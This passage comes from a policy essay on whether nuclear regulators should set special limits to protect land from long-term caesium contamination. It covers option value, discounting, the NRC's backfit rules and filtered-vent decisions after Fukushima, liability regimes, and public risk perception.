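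However, a unique loss still has a finite value. People pay to visit a beach or protect an endangered species, but only up to a point, and Sunstein accepts that governments have to put some value on such things, at least implicitly. Governments have also destroyed communities just as thoroughly by flooding valleys to make reservoirs, and have paid the residents compensation. A district's uniqueness therefore explains why the market price of its houses understates the loss, but regulators can't use it to work out how much more to spend.

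### Why irreversibility alone is not enough

All losses are irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backwards. Sunstein gives the example of a man who plays tennis for an afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon again. If irreversibility is defined this way, a rule requiring special caution for irreversible losses would apply to every loss.

Fisher and Krutilla judge reversibility by whether people can repair the consequences or make up for them. People can easily make up for a lost afternoon, but not for an extinct species. On this view, reversibility is a matter of degree. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* separates how far the harm would fade if people stopped causing it from how far they could reverse it if they tried. By both measures, the closure of land contaminated with caesium is partly reversible, because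 the caesium decays and people can remove topsoil.

Death is irreversible, which is awkward for defenders of a separate limit on land. An explosion that kills ten workers does permanent harm, while even badly contaminated land will be habitable again one day. If irreversibility were all that mattered, regulators should worry more about the explosion. The size of the harm matters too. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but it doesn't call for a special principle. He suggests that irreversibility, in this everyday sense, makes a serious harm more serious but does not make a trivial one important.

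The best reply is that regulators already count deaths, but many of their limits leave out lost land. A separate limit on lost land would correct that omission, and it would be reasonable even if closing a district for a century were less bad than killing ten people. However, this only justifies counting lost land, not giving it extra weight because it is lost for so long.

### When both choices have lasting costs

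Precaution against one irreversible harm can cause another. Sunstein uses nuclear power as an example. A country that wants to avoid irreversible climate change may build more reactors, which also carry a risk of irreversible harm. If it rejects reactors and burns more coal or gas, some of the carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both choices.

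Giving up a technology also reduces flexibility. Roques, Nuttall and colleagues (2005) estimated the value to an electricity company of keeping open the choice between nuclear and gas plants when future fuel and carbon prices are uncertain. The option had value, but less and less as electricity, gas and carbon prices became more closely linked, and the drop was sharp. If electricity prices rise whenever gas prices do, a company with gas plants can recover much of its extra fuel costs and has less need of an alternative.

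Waiting can be especially costly if a technology improves only when people use it. Meunier and Finon (2012), in *Option value of low carbon technologies policies*, modelled a low-carbon technology that becomes cheaper with experience when the future carbon price is uncertain. In their model, the prospect of better information can change the best policy from no early deployment to some, because a country that has built a few plants can expand more cheaply if the carbon price turns out to be high. In the basic theory of irreversible investment, by contrast, uncertainty is a reason to wait.

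Money spent on safety is usually irreversible as well. A company can't recover the cost of a filter if later research shows that it was unnecessary. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, describes the same tension in climate policy, where policymakers must balance the risk of having to cut emissions very quickly against the risk of having invested too cautiously. Sunstein concludes that regulators must compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side. He also warns that the people who pay for an option may be those who can least afford it. This might happen if safety rules made electricity more expensive in a poor country.

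This objection is strongest when the choice is between having reactors and not having them. Most safety rules involve a smaller choice. Sweden kept its reactors when it required filtered vents, and the lasting cost of the rule was the price of the equipment. A government could accept everything Sunstein says about carbon dioxide and still think the filters were worth the money. But if safety rules together become so expensive that companies stop building reactors, the objection becomes strong again.

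### Whether option value applies to accidents

The theory of quasi-option value may not carry over from logging a forest to running a reactor. Logging is a deliberate and irreversible act. A government that lets a reactor run can later stop it, but running it creates a small chance of an accident that contaminates a district and cannot be undone.

Suppose a reactor's benefits are worth 10 per decade and an accident would cost 15,000, including everything the lost land would have provided. The chance of an accident per decade is either one in 15,000 or one in 1,000. Both figures are equally likely, and within ten years research will show which is correct. The expected cost of accidents is therefore either 1 or 15 per decade, so the reactor's net value per decade is either +9 or −5, with an average of +2. Over two decades, ignoring construction costs, the choices are as follows.

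| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Run now, and close the reactor if it proves to be the riskier kind | 2 + ½ × 9 | 6.5 |
| Wait ten years, and run it only if it proves to be the safer kind | ½ × 9 | 4.5 |
| Run now, with no possibility of closing it later | 2 + 2 | 4 |

If the government can close the reactor, running it now beats waiting by 2, the expected net benefit of the first decade. Irreversibility gives no extra reason to delay. It matters only because it makes the accident so harmful, and an ordinary calculation of expected harm already includes that. The 15,000 should include the value of being able to decide later how to use the land, but the analyst multiplies that value by the same small probability as the rest.

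If the government would never close the reactor, however, waiting is worth slightly more than running it now (4.5 against 4), as in the original theory. The result therefore depends heavily on whether governments act on bad news. Once a company has spent billions on a plant, the owner, the workers and the customers all have reasons to want it to keep running. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave a similar reason in 1989 for stopping some projects until officials had studied their environmental effects. He thought people have a deep-rooted instinct not to tear down what they have built. But governments have sometimes closed working reactors, and Germany has closed all of its own.

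Some choices about a reactor are irreversible. No one can move a finished plant away from a city, and adding a strong containment to a plant designed without one may be very expensive. Quasi-option value applies to these choices in the ordinary way and favours remote sites and designs that leave room for later improvements, even if neither seems worth the money on the best current estimate of the risk.

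Another difficulty is that people may be able to learn only by going ahead, whereas in the forest example the information arrives while the planner waits. Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics that this would strengthen the case for going ahead, at least on a small scale. In the first example above, suppose that the answer can be learned only by trying the project, and that a trial one tenth the size is enough to reveal it. The trial yields 1 at first. If the news is good, the planner expands to full size and gains 20, and if it is bad, the planner loses 4. The trial is therefore worth 1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 4 = 9, while going ahead fully and never going ahead are both worth 0.

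Fisher and Hanemann think that uncertainty about environmental costs usually calls for research, which people can do without starting the project. This is partly true of reactors, since engineers can study molten fuel in a laboratory. But operators and regulators have learned much of what they know about unexpected combinations of failures from accidents at working plants. Ten more years of either research or operation would be far too short to show how rare large releases are.

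So quasi-option value gives only modest support to a strict limit on accidental releases. A fixed limit may also be useful because, as Sunstein discusses, people sometimes gain by restricting their own later choices. Regulators come under pressure from industry and from politicians who want results before the next election. A firm limit makes it harder for regulators to accept a little more risk each time someone asks, but it also binds them when the limit is wrong.

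### Why a century counts almost as much as for ever

Cost-benefit analysts usually discount future costs, which means that they count a cost less the later it occurs. At a rate of 3% a year, a loss of 1 that occurs in *t* years is worth 1/1.03^*t* today. If a closed district costs its former users 1 at the end of every year for *T* years, the total is worth

(1 − 1.03^(−*T*)) / 0.03.

At a 3% discount rate, the present value of a constant annual loss is 31.6 times that loss if it lasts 100 years, and 33.3 times (1/0.03) if it never ends. An analyst who uses this rate would therefore treat a century's closure as 95% as costly as permanent closure. The gap is wider at lower rates.

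| Discount rate | Closed for 30 years | Closed for 100 years | Closed for ever | A century as a share of for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.8 | 63.0 | 100 | 63% |
| 2% | 22.4 | 43.1 | 50 | 86% |
| 3% | 19.6 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 95% |

At a 3% discount rate, a district that closes for a century gets nearly all the weight of one that closes for good, so defenders of the irreversibility argument don't need to show that the loss is permanent. But permanence itself hardly counts, because everything that happens after the first hundred years, for all future generations, adds less than 2 to the total. The calculation therefore doesn't capture the feeling that losing land forever is a different kind of thing from losing it for a long time.

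### Duties to later generations

Whether it is fair to discount harm to people who are not yet born depends on the reason for discounting. Economists often divide the rate into two parts:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Here *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The rate *δ* discounts people's welfare merely because it comes later. With income growth of 2% a year, an *η* of 1 and a *δ* of 1%, the discount rate is 3%.

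Many philosophers and some economists reject *δ* because they see no reason why someone's suffering should matter less if that person is born later. In the example, removing it lowers the rate to 2%. At a rate of zero, however, a permanent loss of even 1 a year adds up to infinity, so the slightest chance of losing any land for ever would outweigh every finite benefit. One solution is to keep a very small *δ* to account for the possibility that nobody will be left to use the land.

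The part of the discount rate that comes from growth is easier to defend. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein quotes, thought it made no sense for the present generation to pay for the problems of later ones, who will almost certainly be richer. Later generations will probably also know more, and may have better ways to clean contaminated soil. The economist Vernon Smith adds that expensive precautions today may leave them with fewer resources to deal with any harm that occurs.

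Being richer helps people less if what they lost is unique. If undamaged land becomes scarcer while incomes rise, people will value it more each year, which offsets part of the discount. For instance, if the district's value would have risen by 2% a year, a 3% discount rate becomes an effective rate of about 1%. Closing the district for a century then costs about twice as much as in the 3% row of the table, but only 63% as much as closing it permanently. The ethical dispute over whether money can replace a home district therefore also affects the estimated cost of closing one.

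Another question is whether anyone will compensate the people who lose. At 3%, about 5 pence invested today grows to £1 in a century, which is one justification for counting a £1 loss a century from now as 5 pence today. That justification is much weaker if nobody sets aside the 5 pence. Later residents of a contaminated region did not agree to the risk, and they may have had none of the electricity. Supporters of discounting can answer that these residents inherit roads, factories and knowledge that cheap electricity helped to produce, although those benefits may go to people who live elsewhere.

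The duty to later generations is only part of the case for extra caution about caesium. At a 3% discount rate, the first 30 years account for 59% of the cost of losing land forever, and that part of the cost falls mainly on people who were alive when the accident happened. Later generations bear a larger share when the contaminant does not decay, which is one reason some people want the rules to depend on how long a substance lasts.

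## The view that lost land is a cost to be weighed against other costs

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can accept much of the case for taking long closures seriously, but they see no need for a separate limit. They would put the best available price on the lost land and require a safety measure only if its expected savings exceed its cost.

The main argument for this view is that money spent on protecting land cannot also be spent on other things. Suppose 31 reactors could each use a filter that costs $15 million, for a total of $465 million. If road or hospital improvements in the same country would prevent one death for every $8 million, that money could prevent 58 deaths instead. A regulator who enforces a fixed limit on releases never has to make this comparison.

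The NRC is the clearest example of a regulator that treats lost land as a cost. However, for reactors it has already licensed, it weighs that cost only after first applying a test that excludes lost land.

### Adequate protection and danger to property

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes the NRC responsible for "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Congress never defined the phrase and left its meaning to the regulator's technical judgment, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history published in 2025. Operators must provide whatever adequate protection requires, regardless of cost.

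The Act gives property less protection than health. It lets the NRC license companies that agree to standards "to protect health and to minimize danger to property", but the NRC must protect health and may choose whether to protect property. It can also consider cost when it goes beyond adequate protection. Its discretion is still wide. At the NRC's *Briefing on Economic Consequences* (2012), a public meeting 18 months after the Fukushima accident, the agency's lawyer Lisa London told the five commissioners that they had wide discretion to prevent damage outside a plant, as long as the damage had some link to radiation. The agency interprets "property" broadly, to cover anything from land to lost rent.

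The difference matters most for plants that are already running. The NRC's "backfit rule" limits the changes it can demand after it has licensed a plant. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) describes three regions. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC orders it whatever the cost. The NRC may order a change that goes beyond adequate protection if it would substantially increase protection and is worth the money. It may not order a change that fails these tests, unless the plant is breaking an existing rule. The head of the NRC's staff told the 2012 meeting that very few countries have anything similar. Regulators elsewhere are more inclined to write a requirement and impose it.

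For a change that goes beyond adequate protection, the staff first ask whether it would substantially improve public health and safety. They don't consider property at this step. They compare costs and benefits only if the change passes, and they then count damage avoided outside the plant as a benefit. A device that cost $1 million and prevented $100 billion of damage to land would easily pass a cost-benefit comparison, but it would fail the first step if it prevented hardly any illness.

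A 1988 rule on station blackouts, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power, passed both steps. The staff had estimated that blackouts would damage a reactor core about once in 24,000 years of operation, and that the rule would remove roughly three fifths of that risk. They estimated that it would avoid a radiation dose of 145,000 person-rem, equivalent to sparing 145,000 people 10 mSv each. The staff judged that improvement substantial, then added up the financial effects, including property damage.

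### The large release guideline that the NRC gave up

The NRC's independent advisers on reactor safety considered a limit like Canada's in 1980, when they proposed the first set of numerical safety goals for U.S. reactors. They discussed using the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland as a measure of risk, but did not think anyone yet had a sound basis for a limit. They suggested instead that operators spend up to twice the expected reduction in economic losses on safety improvements, partly because some losses are impossible to quantify. This would have kept the cost-benefit comparison but given extra weight to those losses.

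In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that concern only the risk of death. It also proposed for further study a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. It did not define "large", and its staff spent the next seven years trying to do so.

At one point the NRC staff recommended setting the amount at whatever release would cause an early death outside a typical plant. Around 1992 Ward, who chaired the advisory committee, supported a trial definition that gave no number. It described a release that follows severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system, and early failure or bypass of the containment. Like the staff's definition, it did not mention land.

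The staff recommended giving up in 1993, and the commissioners agreed on 10 June. One reason, according to Travers, was that the guideline would have been stricter than the goals for deaths, however a large release was defined. The NRC (1998) described it as "significantly more restrictive". The NRC's objective for severe core damage is at most once in 10,000 years of operation, so a plant that barely met that objective could satisfy the guideline only if no more than one such accident in 100 caused a large release.

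That is a good reason to drop the guideline only if its sole purpose was to prevent deaths. Sweden had accepted a stricter limit to protect land.

The NRC came to rely instead on the frequency of large *early* releases. Some commissioners remained wary of anything that looked like a goal for protecting property. In 2000 the staff proposed making prevention of severe core damage a goal in its own right. One commissioner approved the proposal but worried that people might wrongly see it as "shifting emphasis to the protection of property rather than public health" (NRC 2000, vote comments).

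### The choice after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident reopened the question because it closed a large area but caused few or no early deaths from radiation. In *Consideration of Economic Consequences within the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Framework*, Borchardt (2012) gave the commissioners three options on behalf of the NRC's staff.

| Option | What the staff would do | Extra staff a year from 2014 | Main supporter in 2012 |
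|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the rules and update cost figures on the existing schedule | None | The nuclear industry |
| 2 | Keep the rules and overhaul the guidance on costs and benefits | 3 to 4 | The NRC's own staff |
| 3 | Study whether to change the rules themselves | 5 to 7 | Union of Concerned Scientists |

Borchardt thought the existing rules were sound, largely because measures that protect people also protect land. If the fuel never melts, or the containment holds, there is no significant contamination. An NRC task force had reached the same conclusion soon after the accident.

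This is true of measures that keep radioactive material inside the plant, but not of evacuation. Good evacuation plans can make land less safe under the NRC's approach. When people can leave reliably, a stronger containment would prevent fewer deaths, so it is harder to show that strengthening it would substantially improve health.

At the September meeting, Ralph Andersen of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, called the contamination in Japan unacceptable "by any measure". But he thought preventing core damage was the most effective way to avoid economic losses, and that the NRC had never needed elaborate estimates of those losses to justify new rules. He wanted any larger change to wait for a broader review of the regulations already under way.

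Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, rejected the division between health and property. Contaminated land costs money because governments close it to protect people's health. If everyone stayed, less money would be lost, but people would receive higher radiation doses. Lyman also pointed out that Fukushima arguably involved no large early release as the NRC defines it, because most people near the plant had left before the biggest releases. A similar accident could therefore happen again without counting as a failure under the NRC's main measure of containment performance.

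His most concrete example was the hydrogen recombiner, a device that removes explosive gas from a containment. In 2000 the NRC's staff proposed controlling the risk that such gas would break a containment at any stage of an accident. The commissioners chose to regulate mainly the first 24 hours and left the later period to voluntary industry guidelines. They also dropped the requirement for recombiners, which might have helped after the first day. Some plants then failed to maintain theirs. This is only one case, but it shows how focusing on early releases can lead a regulator to stop requiring equipment that might protect land.

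The commissioners decided on 20 March 2013, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2012 Commission Papers*. They affirmed the existing approach to contaminated land and approved the overhaul of the guidance. Satorius (2014), in *Plan for Updating the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cost-Benefit Guidance*, reports that they also found economic consequences should not be "equivalent in regulatory character" to adequate protection.

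That finding deals with only one of the changes Borchardt had described. Under one version, the NRC would have acted against serious economic losses without a backfit analysis, as it does for adequate protection. Under a milder version, a safety measure could have passed the first step by substantially reducing *either* the risk to health *or* the economic damage, but would still have had to be worth its cost. Because that version would have let cost-benefit analysis decide, someone who regards land as a cost like any other would seem to have only practical reasons to oppose it. Borchardt mentioned several, including the staff time needed and the uncertainty that any rule change would create for companies.

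### How lost land enters the sum

When a safety measure does reach the cost-benefit stage, the staff usually calculate its benefit to property as

reduction in accident frequency × damage outside the plant per accident.

The damage includes evacuation and relocation, decontamination, discarded food, and land that people cannot use, either temporarily or permanently. Suppose a reactor will run for another 30 years, and a filter that costs $15 million would prevent all the damage from the accidents in which it is needed.

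| Frequency of those accidents | Saving if each costs $10 billion | Saving if each costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 years | $30 million | $300 million |
| One in 100,000 years | $3 million | $30 million |
| One in a million years | $0.3 million | $3 million |

For example, an accident that has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of damage has an expected cost of $1 million a year, or $30 million over 30 years. At a discount rate of 3% this falls to about $20 million, still more than the price of the filter. If such accidents happen only once in a million years, the filter isn't worth buying even to prevent $100 billion of damage.

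The answer depends at least as much on how often accidents happen as on the value of the land. The historical record suggests a rate of about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which is probably too high for a modern American reactor. Safety analyses for individual plants often give much lower figures. In the table, raising the rate from one in a million to one in 10,000 increases the benefit a hundredfold.

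The damage is also uncertain. NRC analysts use a computer program, MACCS2, which divides the surrounding region into small areas and compares the cost of decontaminating each one with the value of its property. Lyman described this as very crude, and said some companies had entered sample costs dating from the early 1990s. He thought more realistic figures could differ by a factor of 10 or even 100. Andersen defended the program as probably one of the best available, but agreed that the results depend on the inputs analysts choose.

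Lyman also feared that averaging the results over many kinds of weather hides days as bad as those at Fukushima, when the wind changed just as the largest release began. If the analyst includes such days and weights them correctly, the average is the right number for calculating expected harm. But the average doesn't show how bad a single accident could be, which matters to anyone who wants to avoid catastrophes as such.

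The value of the closed land is only part of the loss. Al McGartland, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told the commissioners that cleaning up a polluted site also raises the value of property around it. One EPA-backed study found increases of about 12% over a broad area after leaking underground tanks were cleaned up, and another found increases of about 5% for abandoned industrial sites. When businesses and workers return to a district, neighbouring districts benefit too. McGartland thought these regional effects could be much larger than the direct ones, but said they were very difficult to measure. Economists have also used surveys to estimate what people would pay to protect places they never intend to visit, including after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore include more than house prices, although the NRC's usual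 calculation leaves much of this out.

Before 1995 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000 and treated that amount as covering both harm to health and property damage outside the plant. This method makes little sense when evacuation succeeds. If 100,000 people stayed in a contaminated district and received 20 mSv each, the total would be 200,000 person-rem, worth $200 million. If they all left in time, their dose would be zero and so would the calculated damage, even though they had lost their homes. In 1995 the NRC raised the value to $2,000 for health alone and told its staff to estimate property damage separately.

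Even so, Satorius reports that the NRC's staff, after comparing practices abroad, thought their methods for estimating economic losses were more detailed and more often used than those of other nuclear regulators. The NRC raised the value of a person-rem again in 2022, to $5,200. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its regulations and guidance, and to consider the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety, health and the environment. The order gives regulators another benefit to weigh against the cost of a possible accident, but neither it nor the 2022 change made lost land a sufficient reason for a new requirement.

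Some people doubt that any such calculation can be complete. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, argued in a vote on the storage of used fuel that the consequences of a severe accident would be intolerable and that such effects "cannot be wholly measured". NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes her vote. Cost-benefit analysts usually reply that any decision about a safety measure implies a value for the loss, even if the loss is left out of the calculation. If a regulator rejects a $15 million filter that would prevent an accident with a one in 3,000 chance of happening over 30 years, it has implicitly valued the accident at less than $45 billion.

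### Why American reactors have no required filters

The reactors that melted at Fukushima were boiling water reactors with small containments, in which pressure rises quickly during an accident. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the operators of the 31 US reactors with this kind of containment, or a closely related one, to install reliable hardened vents, which are made of strong pipe. The NRC (2012) treated the order as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the vents were worth their cost. The vents had no filters because their main purpose was to remove heat before the fuel melted.

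In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended adding filters, at about $15 million per reactor. They acknowledged that the benefits they could measure in money did not cover this cost, but they also relied on benefits that are hard to price, such as another barrier in case the containment performed worse than expected. The industry preferred a more flexible approach, in which each plant could use water sprays and other measures to keep radioactive material inside. After a public meeting in January 2013, the NRC's commissioners asked the staff to explain why a flexible approach would deal with fewer kinds of accident than a filter.

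On 19 March 2013, the day before their decision on economic consequences, the commissioners declined to order filters. They required vents that would still work after a core melt and told the staff to study filters and the alternatives for a possible new rule. They also told the staff to seek detailed instructions on how far benefits without a monetary value could justify a requirement.

The further study weakened the case for filters under the NRC's rules. By 2015 the staff had calculated that the risk of death from accidents at these reactors was far below the NRC's safety goals, largely because most people would have time to evacuate. No filter could therefore substantially improve health. The commissioners ended work on the rule that August. In an accident, the operators planned to pump water into the damaged reactor or containment. The water would cool the molten fuel and let them keep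 venting through a large pool that already traps much of the caesium.

That plan may give much of the protection of a filter for less money, which is a fair argument against the Swedish approach. Andersen had argued in 2012 that a filter on the vents would not have stopped the worst contamination at Fukushima, because it came from gas that bypassed them. He also thought that reliable vents would probably have prevented that release. But a filter is useful if operators open a vent after the fuel has melted, because gas that would otherwise have leaked out elsewhere then passes through the pipe. Whether the filters were worth $15 million each is still an open question, because the decision rested mainly on the small benefit to health.

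### Who pays when land closes

Cost-benefit analysis requires someone to compare the whole loss with the cost of avoiding it. A company has less reason to do so if other people will bear most of the loss. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry has to pay for an accident. The operator buys as much private insurance as is available on reasonable terms. If the damage exceeds that coverage, the owners of all large power reactors contribute to a common fund. In 2012 the insurance came to $375 million and the fund to $12.2 billion, and by 2024 the total had risen to about $16 billion. The industry is not liable for damage above that total. In that case, a court would approve a plan for dividing the money, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation to provide.

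A family near a plant can't protect itself with ordinary home insurance, because American policies exclude nuclear accidents. Michael Cass of American Nuclear Insurers, the group of companies that insures the plants, told the commissioners that insurers could not know how much they stood to lose if one accident led to claims under both the plant's policy and thousands of home policies. Excluding nuclear accidents from all other policies lets them offer more cover to the plant.

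The family would instead claim against the plant's policy. Cass described how this would work for people who had to leave home for 18 months. The insurers would first pay for food and lodging, then for lost wages or business income. They would also pay to clean a contaminated house or, if it couldn't be cleaned, pay its value before the accident. These payments would cover the main financial losses, but not what the place meant to its residents.

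Payment for cleaning up the wider environment is less certain. The policy covers such costs only if the government orders the work and the accident counts as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify, because the NRC concluded that too little radioactive material had escaped. A Fukushima-sized release would be much more likely to qualify. Pilgrim Watch, a group that campaigned against a reactor in Massachusetts, told the NRC that the fund would probably be unavailable for a large clean-up in any case. Cass's account does not support a claim that broad, but a fund of $16 billion could run out before much of the clean-up had started.

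### What happened under Japan's unlimited liability

Japanese law does not cap an operator's liability, and it makes the operator liable even if nobody can prove negligence. There is an exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply it to Fukushima. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had to arrange cover of only 120 billion yen. Its commercial insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state paid that amount under a separate agreement.

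The real cost was about 200 times larger. In December 2023 the Japanese government estimated it at 23.4 trillion yen:

| Purpose | Estimate in trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Compensation | 9.2 |
| Decommissioning the plant | 8.0 |
| Decontaminating land | 4.0 |
| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 |

All the costs except decommissioning fall outside the plant. They add up to 15.4 trillion yen, or a little over $100 billion at the exchange rate of the time, more than six times the American fund. The accident's total cost could grow. In 2019 the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated it at between 35 trillion and about 80 trillion yen, depending largely on how the contaminated water and the wrecked reactors are dealt with.

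TEPCO could not have paid such sums from its own assets. In 2011 the government created a public body to lend it money without interest, and in 2012 it took control of the company. TEPCO and the other nuclear companies are supposed to repay the compensation over several decades. Their customers pay much of this, and since 2020 people who buy electricity from companies without reactors have also paid a share through grid charges. Taxpayers pay the interest and the cost of storing the soil. The government hopes to recover the cost of decontamination by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit.

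Unlimited liability therefore did not make TEPCO pay the full loss or take enough care. In 2008, three years before the accident, the company calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, but it did not build a higher wall. One accident can't show how companies usually respond to liability, but this one suggests that removing the American cap would change less than its critics hope.

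### Whether the weighing works if the operator does not pay

The liability cap does not have to distort the NRC's calculations. The NRC's analysts count all damage outside the plant, whether the operator, a neighbour or the taxpayer would bear it. If they estimate that damage correctly and the NRC requires every safety measure that is worth its cost, the operator's incentives matter much less, because the operator has to comply.

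Incentives matter more where the regulator leaves decisions to the company, as the NRC did with hydrogen recombiners. An owner has strong reasons to prevent a melt even without any liability, because a melt would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars and perhaps the whole business. But once the fuel has melted, the plant is lost whether or not the caesium escapes. A filter would save little of the owner's property, and above the liability cap, the owner pays the same whether the damage outside the plant is $20 billion or $200 billion. So the owner has the least reason to pay for the equipment that does most to protect land, and the NRC's first test makes it hard for the regulator to require it.

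Critics add that an accident costs a government much more than the cleanup. The state has to house displaced people, monitor their health and support districts that have lost their taxpayers. Japan also shut its other reactors after the accident, and the government estimated that replacement fuel cost an extra 3.6 trillion yen in 2013 alone. Macfarlane asked the 2012 meeting where an analyst should stop counting such effects. McGartland's rule was to include anything that people would pay to avoid, but he had never applied it to a loss on this scale. Part of the fuel bill also resulted from political decisions rather than the accident itself, because Japan could have restarted its undamaged reactors sooner.

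Supporters of the nuclear industry reply that other companies do not pay for all the damage they cause either. At the time of the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, American law limited an oil company's liability for an offshore spill to the cost of cleanup plus $75 million in damages. BP waived the limit and paid more than $60 billion, but a smaller company could not have paid that much. Bankruptcy also limits what companies pay, even where the law sets no cap. In January 2014 a chemical from a storage tank owned by Freedom Industries contaminated the water supply of about 300,000 people in West Virginia, and the company filed for bankruptcy eight days later. The nuclear fund at least guarantees a large sum in advance, and most people who live near chemical works have no such guarantee.

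This is a good answer to the charge that nuclear companies have a unique privilege. But it also means that regulators can't rely on liability to protect land from any industry whose worst accidents cost more than its companies own. Regulators have to count the loss of land themselves, and their rules have to treat a large enough loss as sufficient reason for a safety measure, even when few lives are at stake.

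## The view that fear of radiation makes the rules too strict

The amount of land an accident closes depends partly on where the weather carries caesium and partly on what dose officials decide is too high to live with. In the simulated release from Olkiluoto, a government that moved people out at 10 mSv a year instead of 1 mSv would close one fortieth as much land in average weather. Some critics think governments set this dose far too low because the public is afraid of radiation. If they are right, much of the land that accidents have closed could have stayed open, and its loss is a weaker reason for expensive safety equipment.

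The calculated danger to any one person is small. Radiation experts commonly estimate that 1,000 mSv received slowly adds about 5 percentage points to someone's chance of dying of cancer. By the linear no-threshold model, 20 mSv adds 0.1 points. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, according to a figure the NRC quotes. The first year's dose would therefore raise the chance from 20% to 20.1% for someone who stayed in a district that American guidelines would empty. If later doses declined as they did in Fukushima Prefecture, a lifetime there would raise it to between 20.3% and 20.4%. Many people would accept that increase to keep their home and their job.

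### How people judge hazards

In the 1970s the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk: students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while the risk assessors ranked it 20th.

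The students and League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in a normal year of anything on the list, but they expected about 100 times as many in a disastrous year. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths closely, with a correlation of about 0.9, while the other groups' rankings followed it only loosely.

To find out what else mattered, Slovic and colleagues had everyone score the thirty items on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People who thought a hazard uncontrollable usually also thought it catastrophic, deadly and unfair to those who bear it. Psychologists call this cluster of characteristics "dread". Another cluster, "unknown", covers hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to do harm.

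Slovic reported in a 1987 review, summarised by the public health blog The Pump Handle (2013), that the higher a hazard scored on characteristics such as dread, the more people wanted it reduced and the stricter the regulation they called for. The original groups contained only about 110 people, most of them from Oregon, but Slovic's team got similar results when it repeated the ratings in 1987.

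Critics of nuclear regulation conclude from this that regulators set the strictest rules for the hazards that frighten people most, not those that kill most, because regulators answer to politicians, who answer to voters. The surveys support only part of that argument. They show what people want from regulators, but not how far regulators comply. The NRC's treatment of lost land shows that a regulator can resist public concern for decades.

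### Stigma

Fear can also reduce the value of places and goods that are not dangerous. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took a caesium-137 source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died and about 250 had measurable contamination, but some 112,000 went to be checked. Hotels in other cities turned away Goiânia residents, and buyers avoided food and clothing from the whole surrounding state, although hardly any of it could have been near the caesium. Rice from Fukushima Prefecture similarly sold at a discount for years after tests had stopped finding any above the legal limit.

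*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why an event that experts consider minor sometimes has large social and economic effects. It argued that a hazard's effects depend on how people, the media and institutions respond to it, as well as on the physical danger. On this account, strict precautions may increase fear. When a government sends workers in protective suits to scrape up a school playground, parents may reasonably conclude that the playground was dangerous.

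This makes it harder to put a price on lost land. A farmer whose clean rice nobody will buy has lost as much income as one whose rice is contaminated. McGartland's rule is to count anything people would pay to avoid, so an analyst following it should include that loss. Critics object that fear would then justify stricter rules, which might create more fear. But the farmer's loss is real, whatever caused it. A stronger containment may not be the cheapest way to prevent that loss, because an independent testing programme might restore buyers' confidence for much less.

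### What societies spend to save a life

In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues published the best-known comparison of life-saving measures. They collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States and divided each measure's net cost, in 1993 dollars, by the years of life it would save. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical treatment, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, a category that included radiation. One estimate for emission standards at nuclear power plants was about $100 million. On these figures, a country could save many more lives by moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest.

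The list is old, and it included many proposals that nobody had carried out, so it does not show what Americans spent. More recently, the NRC has valued each person-rem avoided at $5,200. By the 5% estimate, about 2,000 person-rem cause one death, so the NRC in effect values preventing a death from radiation at about $10 million. Other American agencies use similar amounts for deaths on the roads or at work. But the NRC found in 2026 that companies vary widely in what they will pay to reduce a dose, and that their benchmarks are generally far higher than its own. A company that paid $50,000 per person-rem would be spending $100 million per death prevented.

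These comparisons are good evidence that some operators spend too much on reducing small doses in normal operation. They are much weaker evidence about equipment that prevents large releases, because they count only years of life and leave out the land that a filter or a stronger containment protects.

### Whether lowering doses has a stopping point

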